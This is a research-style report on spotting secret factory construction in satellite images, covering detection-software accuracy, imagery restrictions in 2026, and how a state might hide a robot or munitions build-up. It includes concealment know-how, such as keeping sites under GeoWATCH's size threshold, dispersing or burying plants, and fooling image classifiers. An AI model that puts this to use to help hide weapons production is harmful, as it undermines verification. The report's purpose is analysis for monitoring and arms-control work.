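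| Region | F1 score | Share of other ground wrongly marked as construction |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 71.0% | 11.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 62.6% | 5.9% |
| New Zealand | 42.3% | 2.4% |
| Weakest of five US regions | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Peru | 0% | 0.4% |
| Mean of all 17 | 43.1% | 2.5% |

Software with an F1 score of roughly 43% could have found 80% of the sites with 30% of its alarms correct, or only 30% of the sites with 77% of its alarms correct. An analyst looking for secret factories would prefer the first, because checking a false alarm takes some time, but missing a site might delay its discovery by years.

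If software wrongly marked 2.5% of China, an analyst would have to check 240,000 km², about the area of Britain. The true figure would probably be lower, because the test regions are the size of cities, and a desert has fewer roofs and car parks for the software to mark by mistake.

The errors probably come more from the difficulty of separating the right kind of construction from all the other changes on the ground than from low resolution. Sites of 8,000 m² or more are visible even in Landsat images. When the researchers removed the Sentinel-2 images from one version of the model and left only Landsat's 30 m pixels, its F1 score on their test set fell from 37.2% to 35.8%.

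Crall and colleagues chart GeoWATCH's scores over 18 months, and later versions scored higher on both the training regions and the withheld ones. An outside evaluation team calculated these scores, which makes the trend more credible than a company's own test, but the article does not list the values. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* says that the team beat its targets in the programme's second phase. BlackSky, another contractor, says its SMART tools analyse more than 20% of the Earth's surface every month. That figure measures coverage, not how many sites the tools miss.

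### From construction to purpose

Christopher Ratto and others from the test team published a further evaluation in 2025 of how well software finds construction sites and classifies their phases. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues write in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) that identifying the type of building was not the evaluation's central task. They are trying to add that step with a language model that accepts images and is meant to describe what is happening at a site, how far the work has progressed and what the building might be for.

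They took 21,837 Sentinel-2 images of 730 SMART sites and wrote three questions with known answers about each, on the type of building, the phase of work and the location, for a total of 65,511. Pairing images of the same site from different dates produced another 2.3 million examples about what had changed. They also adapted an open model, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral-7B, to take several dated images at once. They have reported no test results, so it is not known whether the model performs better than the older software.

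The training labels limit what such a model could learn. Ramirez and colleagues give "this completed building is likely a data center" as an example of the output they want, but the labels distinguish only commercial, industrial, two kinds of residential, and other buildings. "Industrial" covers munitions factories, warehouses and power plants. The images are also coarse. Most are about 50 by 50 pixels and cover 500 m by 500 m, so each pixel is about 10 m across, and a whole row of a data centre's chillers may fill only a few pixels.

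Software can learn to detect construction more easily than to identify what is being built. The stages of building look alike everywhere, so one model can learn them from malls in Dubai and flats in Rio de Janeiro. The visible features that reveal a site's purpose differ between industries, so each industry would need its own training examples, and some plants have none.

### Why rare sites produce mostly false alarms

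Even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms if the sites it looked for were rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 new building sites, 100 of which are secret weapons plants, and the software detects 90% of the secret plants and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary sites. It would give 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be correct, and the F1 score would be about 15%.

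A total of 100,000 sites is not extreme. In a second, larger set of regions, SMART's staff marked more than 28,500 building sites in 183,000 km², or one per 6.4 km². At that density, 100,000 sites would occupy 640,000 km², about 7% of China. A whole country would have fewer sites per km², since the team presumably chose regions with plenty of construction.

The table shows what changes the result. In every row the test catches 90% of the secret plants.

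| Secret plants among 100,000 sites | Ordinary sites wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100, after a second independent test | 1% in each test | 81 | 10 | 89% |

A second test helps most when its errors are independent of the first test's. A sharper photograph of the same roof may repeat the first error, whereas customs data or a power company's load figures probably would not. An analyst checking 20 alarms a day would need about 11 working weeks to investigate all 1,089, which is manageable for an intelligence agency but a lot for a think tank.

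A larger share of alarms is correct in places where little else is being built. In the desert around Yumen, in Gansu, a program that flagged every new building site might have been mostly right, because the silos made up most of the construction there. SMART's test regions were cities and their surroundings, so its scores are a poor guide to how the software would have done in Gansu.

### Misleading the software

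Researchers have studied how to mislead image-reading software for more than a decade. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) covers threats to software that analyses satellite images and cites work on two main methods. In one, the attacker adds a pattern to an object or image that makes the software misclassify it. In the other, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the software later makes a chosen mistake. Some of these studies used aerial or satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone has used either method to hide a real building or construction site from satellite search software.

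Painting a pattern on a roof to fool a program that searches whole regions would be harder than fooling one that reads a single photograph. The pattern would have to be many metres wide to affect 10 m pixels, and it would have to work for several satellites with different cameras. It would also come too late, because the bare earth is visible for months before there is a roof to paint.

A builder could more easily stay below the software's thresholds. Kitware has published GeoWATCH's code and trained model, so anyone can run it on images of their own site, although an intelligence agency would probably use its own version with different settings. The hall, yard and access road would together have to cover less than 7,200 m², which might leave 3,000 m² for the hall. Matching the floor space of Alabuga's first two halls would then take about 25 sites, far enough apart that the software did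 not merge them. The builder would also face the same drawbacks of dispersal as Ukraine's drone makers.

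## When imagery is withheld

Searching for hidden construction, by eye or with software, requires images that someone is willing to sell or give away. Two American companies, Planet and Vantor, have for years supplied much of the war-zone imagery that journalists, researchers and aid groups use (Jassem, 2026, *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*). The US government licenses both companies and is their largest customer. It has used both roles to limit who could get images of Israel, Ukraine and the Middle East.

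### Shutter control

Since 1992, every American operator of a private imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains that the licences contain a *shutter control* provision, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. Such an order is hard to challenge as press censorship because it goes to a satellite company, not a newspaper.

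A US licence applies to a company's images of any place, so Washington can restrict Planet's images of Iran, France or Nevada. It has no such power over Airbus's European satellites. Some companies are harder to classify. ICEYE, for example, is Finnish but has an American subsidiary, and CJR counts it among the smaller US providers.

According to CJR, the government has never formally invoked shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country sharply. In 2020, the government narrowed its shutter control power, so restrictions must now cover the "smallest area" and last for the "shortest period necessary". It also acknowledged that foreign satellites can collect much of the same data.

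### The limit on images of Israel

Congress wrote a limit into law for one country, Israel. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, American agencies may license images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already on the commercial market. Senator Jon Kyl introduced the amendment in 1996, after the government had declassified old spy satellite photographs that he thought could harm Israel's security. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian think tank, writes that Israeli officials were reportedly lobbying at the time for a 3 m resolution limit on all commercial images of the country. It also notes that the amendment names only Israel, which leaves its application to the West Bank and Gaza unclear.

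NOAA set the limit at 2 m and changed it to 40 cm in 2020. By then, analysts could already buy sharper images abroad, since the French Pléiades satellites had offered images with 50 cm pixels since 2012. By the amendment's test of commercial availability, the 2 m limit was out of date for about eight years before foreign competition ended it.

The 2 m limit on image resolution would have done little to hide a large factory. A hall of 200 m by 100 m covers 5,000 pixels at 2 m, and the limit did not affect Planet's 3 m images, which were already coarser. The limit mainly hid the details that help analysts identify a site. A lorry, for example, covers about five pixels by one at 2 m but 25 by six at 40 cm.

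### Ukraine's access in March 2025

The US government withheld imagery from Ukraine in its role as a customer. It buys images from Maxar, now Vantor, and shares them with allies through an online platform. In early March 2025 President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and his administration suspended Ukrainian accounts on the platform. Maxar confirmed the suspension on 7 March. The US agreed on 11 March to resume sharing intelligence, so the cut-off probably lasted about a week.

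The decision did not use any licensing power or forbid Maxar to sell images to Ukraine directly. Ukraine had another supplier in ICEYE, whose radar images Ukraine's intelligence service uses, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026). But it continued to rely on Maxar, now called Vantor, and by June 2026 Ukrainian soldiers could order the company's images from the front line and receive them about 15 minutes after the satellite took them.

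The episode made more governments interested in owning satellites, CJR reports. Planet now builds satellites for Japan, Germany and Sweden and gives them control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*. Governments that own satellites are safer from a foreign cut-off, but they don't have to share their images with the public.

Ukraine has also asked for restrictions. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia might exploit them.

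### The Middle East in 2026

The largest restrictions by area followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet tightened its rules in three steps, and the European Union delayed the release of its free Sentinel images of several areas.

| Date | Supplier | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | 4-day delay for the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
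| 9 to 11 March | Planet | 14-day delay, extended to Iran and allied bases |
| 28 March | EU (Sentinel) | 24-hour delay for the eastern Mediterranean, Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank |
| 4 April | Planet | Indefinite hold on images of the region taken since about 9 March |
| by early July | Planet | Images of Iran available again |
| 15 July | EU (Sentinel) | 24-hour delay for the Gulf of Oman |
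| by November | Planet | Partial return of other Middle East images |

Sources differ on the date of the second step. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March.

Planet described the first step as its own decision and did not say whether officials had asked for it, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*. For the third step, however, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. In an email to customers, Planet called this a voluntary measure. The company would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest, and expected the policy to last until the war ended, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution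 Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026).

Vantor also restricted access but denied that the government had asked it to, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*. The company called its policy long-standing. TRT World reports that Vantor never released images of bases used by American or allied forces.

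A request to withhold imagery can work almost as well as an order when it comes from a satellite company's biggest customer. The researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs made this point in a New York Times opinion piece, summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025. Ballinger and Toombs also report that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could increase the government's influence over them.

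Officials feared that Iran would use the images to aim at American troops. Sam Lair, who studies missile plants, told CJR that a two-week delay would be enough to prevent that. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing pictures, such as those of a bombed girls' school. CJR found no evidence that Iran's forces had used images from American companies, and several news outlets reported that Iran got images from China and targeting data from Russia. These points make the military case for an indefinite hold look weak, though they don't establish the government's motive.

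Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no earlier restriction seemed to have covered so large a region. But Planet had delayed images of Gaza by 30 days during the war there. Nathaniel Raymond of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab told CJR that such limits were "business as usual" and that the difference in 2026 was that the public knew about them.

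### What analysts used instead

Many newsrooms switched to Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the Sentinel satellites. Bellingcat mapped damage across Iran and the Gulf with a tool that uses Sentinel-1 radar. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) cites Joseph Clark of The Economist, who said careful analysis of Copernicus images can sometimes reveal as much as sharp commercial images. Other newsrooms bought images from Airbus or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany.

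The free images were also restricted, though much less severely. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, compared when Sentinel images were taken with when they appeared online, and found 24-hour delays over four areas. The delays over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden dated from 2025 and affected only Sentinel-2. The EU had publicly announced only the delay over the Gulf of Oman, which it decided on after an American request.

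Planet's images of Iran were available again by early July. LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting, says that restrictions still covered Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza then. LB.ua cites Euractiv's report that the American request for the EU's Gulf of Oman delay arrived in May and that the foreign ministers of all 27 member states approved it on 13 July. Two weeks later the EU declared the published decision null and void, but Williams found that the delay itself continued. In November the European Commission confirmed "restrictive measures" without naming the areas, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*.

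### Late images and missing images

A delay that makes images useless for news may hardly matter for tracking construction. The EU's 24-hour delay and Planet's initial 14-day delay are trivial for a building that takes months to put up. Even an indefinite hold need not destroy evidence if the satellites keep taking pictures. Planet later released about 250,000 sharp images taken from 9 March onward, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. The Doves' archive should have few gaps, but a hold that stops customers from ordering sharp images could leave permanent gaps.

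Both tunnel areas at Behjatabad, Iran, appeared while Planet was withholding its images of the country, yet free Sentinel-2 images were enough to date them afterwards. The site went undetected for almost a year, and Planet's hold covered only about four months of that time, so it may have contributed to the delay but cannot explain most of it.

A four-month hold on imagery could still help a builder. Some halls at Russia's Alabuga drone factory went from first groundworks to finished shell in three to six months. Images released afterwards would reveal the floor plan, but a rival would have lost that time to respond.

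### What a search would lose without Planet

Asianet Newsable describes Planet's fleet as the only one that photographs all of the Earth's land every day. Planet benefits from that description, but none of the other suppliers compared earlier combines 3 m resolution with almost daily coverage. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said satellites used to photograph only places people already knew to look at. Without Planet's Doves, a public search for unknown sites would depend mainly on Sentinel-2.

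Searches that relied on Sentinel-2 instead of the Doves would take longer and miss smaller buildings. With a 20% chance of a clear view on each pass, the average wait would rise from five days to between 10 and 15. The loss of detail matters more. The domes that Roderick Lee found at Ordos in Sentinel-2 images covered about 41 pixels. That many pixels cover about 4,100 m² at Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution but only about 370 m² at the Doves' 3 m. Many workshops and small halls fall between these two sizes. A hall of 38,000 m², like the first two at Alabuga, would still cover 380 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image.

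Sharp commercial images could replace the Doves for watching a known site but not for searching a country. CJR puts the price of an Airbus image in the low hundreds of dollars. At $200 each, one image a week of a single site costs about $10,000 a year. Covering China once would take over 120,000 images of the size Lewis and Eveleth described and cost about $24 million. ICEYE's 3 m radar mode covers 1,500 km² per scene, so covering China once would take 6,400 scenes.

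### When the builder is the United States or an ally

The licensing power covers American companies' images of the United States as well as their images of Iran. The government has never formally invoked shutter control for any site, domestic or foreign. No informal request to withhold images of American factories appears to have become public. Epoch AI has measured American data centres from satellite images, and aerial photographs revealed xAI's extra gas turbines in Memphis. Map services often blur sensitive American sites, but this doesn't affect the images that satellite companies sell.

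The 2020 wording is poorly suited to hiding a factory. An order covering only the smallest necessary area would help outsiders locate the site, because they can map restricted areas. Ballinger did this for the Middle East, and Williams worked out undisclosed Sentinel delays from public time stamps. A much larger zone would conceal the location better, but it would be harder to justify, and farmers, insurers and local governments that use the images would complain. A build-up lasting years would also be hard to cover under the "shortest period" limit.

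A government can also ask a company informally to withhold images. The request needs no legal justification, and a company that depends on defence contracts has good reason to agree. Vantor's policy on bases would also help the government keep images back if the new plant stood on a military site.

Imagery restrictions have protected allies more than American factories. The 2 m limit covered Israel for over two decades, and the 2026 restrictions covered the Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia. Yet Lair and Michael Duitsman followed the Saudi missile plant at al-Duwadimi in Planet images taken up to September 2026. Planet must have released those images later or made an exception, so the restrictions did not hide the plant for long.

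### Can a blackout last?

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that such restrictions work. After American companies stopped supplying images of the Middle East, he said, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Ballinger told Internazionale that companies around the world now operate thousands of satellites, so Iran could get what it wanted from China. The Pentagon could not buy out the fleets of several countries today, especially a rival's, as it could one satellite in 2001.

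During the war, Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites belonging to the US and its partners. Washington Post reporters compared them with older Planet images and newer Copernicus ones and concluded that Iran's images appeared genuine. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures were missing from Iran's images, but the reporters found them in the older Planet ones.

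That is strong evidence that images of known places can't be withheld for long. A rival government has good reason to publish embarrassing pictures, and free images can confirm the outlines. But the reporters already knew where the bases were. To find an unknown factory in Nevada, someone would first have to search a large area, and a Chinese company with suitable images might sell them to its own government and not to the public. Chinese suppliers also have little reason to publish images of secret construction in China, so outside researchers there depend more on American and European companies. The US can also punish foreign suppliers, as it did in May 2026 when it imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing satellite images to Iran.

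The free alternatives also depend on governments. CJR reports that the Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and asked NASA to study whether private companies could take it over. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager, co-founded the non-profit Common Space to build a satellite for journalists and aid groups. Common Space still has to raise the money and find a country outside American jurisdiction that will license the satellite.

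## Could a robot or munitions build-up be hidden?

A state that tried to hide a rapid build-up of robot or munitions factories would face the same observers who found China's missile silos and Russia's drone plant. The table shows how outsiders found these and other projects. The lag runs from the first ground works unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Case | Detection lag | Build time | How outsiders found it | What stayed unknown |
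|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen silos, China | about 15 months | under 2 years to the first uncovered silos | a student recognised shelters in 3 m images | how many silos hold missiles |
| Hami and Ordos silos, China | 3 to 5 months | not dated | researchers searched for the same domes | how many silos hold missiles |
| Launch pads near Hami | up to 6 years | up to 6 years | a news agency studied images | purpose |
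| Aircraft carrier, Dalian | under a year | about 2.5 years to launch, if on time | amateurs watched a known dock | propulsion |
| Submarine at Shanghai, 2026 | whole construction period | not known | it appeared in the water | type and propulsion |
| Alabuga drone plant, Russia | 10 months from conversion | 3 to 11 months for most halls | a press report, then US government images | output |
| Horinger data centre, China | none | 20 months to first operation | the owner announced it | which chips are inside |
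| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 3 to 7 years | not known | US officials, after Iran's own letter | when work really began |
| Pickaxe Mountain, Iran | weeks | over 5 years, unfinished | Iran announced a site in the mountains | contents |
| Behjatabad tunnels, Iran | under 12 months | unfinished | image analysts | purpose |
| Ukraine's drone workshops | most never found | none, in existing rooms | the government publishes only totals | locations |

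The lags were short where people were already watching the site, or where they had just learned to recognise a shape and searched for it again. At Alabuga, builders finished most halls in less time than outsiders took to identify the plant, so a similar factory could be ready to run before anyone abroad knew what it was. The table also overstates how well observers detect construction, because it can list only projects that somebody disclosed or found.

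### How fast factories might multiply

A 15-month lag would hardly matter if robot output doubled every ten years. Three recent forecasts project much faster growth, though on different assumptions.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes growth in stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. Forethought expects output to rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year.

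Forethought reached the one-year figure in two ways. The first starts from American factories, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so they would take about two years to reproduce themselves. AI management might shorten that by a factor of two to four. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

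Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because robots become cheaper as firms make more of them. It thinks the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in robot numbers. If it took three doublings, robot numbers would double yearly for three years, then every six months for 18 months, then every three months. By the start of that last stage, four and a half years in, there would be 64 times as many robots.

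In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast production could grow if machines did all the work, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If all output went into new capacity, production would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

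Binder expects a slower start, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Total production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four years. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for a fully automated economy to double. Such an economy would do without offices and other things that only human workers need, and would use cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

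The third forecast leaves out robots that build robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand suddenly surged, the time needed to build new factories would limit production at first. Building a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

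After that, the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drones don't need these gears, and their production could reach 100 to 200 million a year.

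Munitions output has grown at similar speeds without AI. Denain and Rivière calculate that American tank output grew 4.47-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every 5.6 months. American and European artillery shell output grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, doubling every 16 months.

### What a detection lag is worth

If capacity doubles every *T* months and outsiders need *L* months to identify the build-up, capacity grows in the meantime by a factor of

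2^(*L*/*T*)

Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production matches the same formula with *L* = 24 and *T* = 12. The table applies the formula to three lags: 5 months for Hami, 10 for Alabuga's conversion and 15 for Yumen.

| Detection lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
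| 15 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

The formula assumes that the build-up grows steadily from the first day and stays entirely hidden until outsiders identify all of it at once. It also assumes that the public lag is the one that matters, though a rival's intelligence agency may know sooner, as American officials probably did with the silos. But a rival also needs time to respond. If it took 12 months to decide and build, a 15-month lag would become 27 months, and with yearly doubling the factor would rise from 2.4 to 4.8.

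The starting size of a hidden sector matters as much as its growth factor. A sector that starts with 5% of a rival's capacity and doubles every year would reach 12% after 15 months, far too little for a decisive lead. If it doubled every three months, it would reach 160%.

Doubling every three months is out of reach with present factories, mainly because of construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* includes a simple model in which each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of *d* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

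*g* = *a* × e^(−*gd*)

and the doubling time in years is 0.69/*g*. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the same series, puts the effective delay at about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, *d* is 0.25. To double every three months, *a* would have to be about 5.5, so each factory would have to produce more than five times its own value in new capital every year. American factories produce about half their value.

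Single firms can grow that fast from a small base. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH, quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), says it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in under nine months, doubling every 2.7 months. These figures appear to be production capacity, which may be well above sales.

Hidden growth of this kind would also have to happen early, before anyone had a reason to look. In Forethought's scenario, growth reaches a doubling every three months only after several slower doublings, by which time the state would already have a huge robot industry. The 32-fold factor therefore fits a known industry that suddenly speeds up better than a secret one that starts from nothing.

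### How much floor space a million robots would need

UBTECH's new plant at Liuzhou, in southern China, can serve as a basis for an estimate. It has a floor area of 14,000 m² and a design capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, a state-media report of the company's announcement. Two other plants give similar estimates. EngineAI (2026) announced one in Shenzhen, and Denain and Rivière describe the other, Agility's RoboFab in the United States, assuming that the company will reach 60% of its target.

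| Plant | Floor area | Robots a year | Floor space for a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 14,000 m² | 10,000 | 1.4 million m² |
| EngineAI, Shenzhen | about 12,000 m² | 10,000, presumably a year | 1.2 million m² |
| Agility RoboFab | 6,500 m² | 6,000 | 1.1 million m² |

All three rows are based on what companies say they will produce. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that output per square metre, making a million a year would take 13 to 43 million m² of factory floor.

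The estimate could also be too high. UBTECH says that one robot leaves the line every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days. Running day and night, the line could make over 50,000 a year in the same building, so making a million a year would need only about 0.27 million m². That would be more than two doublings of capacity without any construction.

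The 1.4 million m² of plants for a million-robot industry would be less than 1% of the factory space China completes in a year. CEIC's *China Construction*, which republishes official statistics, lists the floor area of factories and related buildings completed in each province. In 2022, 21 of China's 31 provincial-level regions completed about 409 million m², and the robot plants would be 0.3% of that. The 21 regions don't include large industrial provinces such as Zhejiang and Shandong. However, the category covers more than factories in the narrow sense, which made up only 15.8 million of the 27.1 million m² completed in Anhui in 2021, according to CEIC. If that share held across all 21 regions, they would have completed about 240 million m² of such factories, and the robot plants would be 0.6% of that.

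Assembly halls are only part of the industry, since other plants make the gears, motors, batteries and chips. None of the three companies gives a figure for its suppliers' floor space. If the suppliers needed nine times as much as the assembly halls, the total would be 14 million m² for a million robots, or 3.4% of the 409 million m². Ordinary yearly changes in a single province can be larger than that. Between 2021 and 2022, completions rose by 23 million m² in Jiangsu and fell by 25 million m² in Hubei.

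On the same assumptions, making ten million robots a year would need 140 million m² of floor space. That is a third of a year's completions in the 21 regions, or about a tenth if builders spread the work over three years. It would probably show up in national figures for steel and cement. The build-up would stand out sooner in provinces with little industry. Gansu, where the Yumen silos are, completed 1.3 million m² in 2022, so the assembly halls for a million robots would double its total. This comparison holds only if the statistics record buildings by location rather than by where the contractor is registered.

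### What hiding costs in speed

A state could try to hide its factories by making them look like ordinary halls, converting existing plants, spreading production across many small sites or building underground. The growth model above gives a rough idea of how much each method would slow the build-up. The base case is a state that builds halls in the open in six months and doubles its capacity every year, which requires an *a* of 0.82. The other rows change only the construction time or the machinery.

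| Way of building | Assumption | Doubling time | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or ordinary-looking halls | 6 months to build | 12 months | 8 times |
| New halls in a Western country | 2 years to build | 17 months | 4.5 times |
| Converted plants | 8 months to refit | 13 months | 7.3 times |
| Dispersal | 6 months, but twice the machinery per robot | 22 months | 3.1 times |
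| Burial | 3.5 years to dig and fit out | 20 months | 3.4 times |

The delay in the burial row is the time the main excavation at Pickaxe Mountain took. The model applies this delay to machines as well as buildings, which overstates how much burial slows growth, but it leaves out the extra expense of digging. The results are useful for comparing the methods but are a poor guide to how fast a real country would grow.

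### Ordinary-looking halls

A robot assembly plant needs no blast walls, cooling towers or deep pits. The Liuzhou plant is 13.8 m high and covers about as much ground as two football pitches, and satellite images would show little to distinguish it from a furniture factory. A hundred such plants would make a million robots a year. If all of China's yearly factory construction went into halls that size, the 21 regions would complete about 29,000 of them. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) counted 4.236 million industrial companies at the end of 2023. An analyst using software to search for the robot plants would mostly find unrelated factories.

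This method barely slows a build-up, which makes it the most attractive of the four. It works much less well for munitions, because blast walls and earth banks reveal a plant that handles explosives. A drone maker can build airframes in a plain hall and handle the explosives at another site, though even Alabuga eventually added a probable warhead store.

Parts supply is the main weakness in hiding a robot build-up. Making a million humanoids a year would take 6 million planetary reducers (gear units) and 4 million reducers of another type. Both figures are twice what the world makes now. Foreign makers would notice orders on that scale, and so would robot firms that could no longer get gears. A state could build its own gear plants in more ordinary halls. Denain and Rivière think that is feasible, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chips, and Chinese firms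 are already expanding. But the state would have to build the gear plants first, and they would need special machine tools that other buyers also watch.

### Converted plants

American carmakers converted their factories to make military vehicles in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière estimate that American firms can refit a whole car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot (280,000 m²) Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. At the Liuzhou ratio of output to floor area, a plant that size could make about 200,000 humanoids a year.

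Converting an existing factory leaves no new ground works to find in satellite images. In Western countries it is also faster than building a new one. In China, where a new factory can be ready in 6 to 9 months, conversion saves little time, so the main reason to do it would be secrecy.

However, a converted factory has to stop making whatever it made before. Dealers would run out of cars, parts makers would lose orders, and laid-off or retrained workers would talk. A state could convert plants that had already closed, but there are fewer of those. The supply of existing plants is also limited. If a state filled 20 plants the size of Louisville with robot lines, it could make about 4 million robots a year. That is five doublings from 125,000 a year, after which it would have to build new halls, either openly or in secret.

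Forethought's first stage would need even less construction than conversion, since AI would raise output inside existing factories. A tenfold rise would be 3.3 doublings with hardly any change to the buildings. That seems too high for plants that already run day and night, such as steelworks and chip factories, where machines rather than workers limit output. It is more plausible for assembly lines that stand idle at night, where the outside evidence would be fuller car parks, more lorries and a higher electricity bill.

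### Dispersal

Ukraine's workshops are the best evidence that dispersal works. Denain and Rivière report that Ukrainian makers of small drones started without factories and reached output of over 2 million a year. Because drone production can start this way, they expect it to respond to new demand faster than humanoid production. AI might also remove one of the main drawbacks of dispersal, the difficulty of managing hundreds of small teams. Forethought suggests that AI systems could track everyone's work on a complicated project and adjust the plan in real time.

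AI management would not stop machines from standing idle in small workshops. In the model, doubling the machinery per robot to account for this idle time slows growth slightly more than burial does. The problem affects humanoids more than small drones, because each UBTECH robot goes through more than four hours of testing, and precision gears need expensive machine tools that a firm would want to run all day.

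More sites also mean more chances of exposure. Suppose each site has a 1% chance a year of being exposed by a leak, an accident or an image. With 100 independent sites, the chance that at least one is exposed in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 sites, it is over 99%. A single exposed workshop would reveal that a programme exists but not how big it is, unless the sites looked alike, as China's silo shelters did.

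### Burial

Burying a plant hides its size and contents better than any other method. It also protects the plant from attack, which was probably the main reason for burying the sites in Iran and North Korea. But burial is the hardest method to scale up. At Pickaxe Mountain, Iran appears to have dug roughly 240 m² of floor a month. At that rate, 100 sites working in parallel would need almost five years to dig out the 1.4 million m² needed to make a million robots a year.

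With rooms 5 m high, the miners would remove 7 million m³ of rock, producing about 11 million m³ of spoil, or over a million lorry loads. That would fill more than a hundred heaps of 100,000 m³, each of which might pass for quarry waste on its own. Running the lines day and night would cut all these figures to about a fifth, and using existing mines would avoid most of the digging, as it did for Germany's V-2 plant in 1943.

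Robots might dig much faster than Iran's crews, since they could work around the clock and need less air and safety equipment, but nobody has shown this at scale. At the digging speeds seen so far, burial suits a small and valuable part of a programme, such as a warhead store or a command centre, better than a mass-production industry that has to keep doubling.

### Why scale might be impossible to hide

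A build-up across the whole economy would be the hardest to hide, because robots that build more robots need far more than assembly halls. In Binder's model, the fastest-growing economy consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and construction. Each doubling requires as many new power stations, mines and smelters as were built before it. These are large and have distinctive shapes, and power stations give off heat that satellites can record. A state could hide final assembly, but its rivals could still see the steelworks and power lines that feed it.

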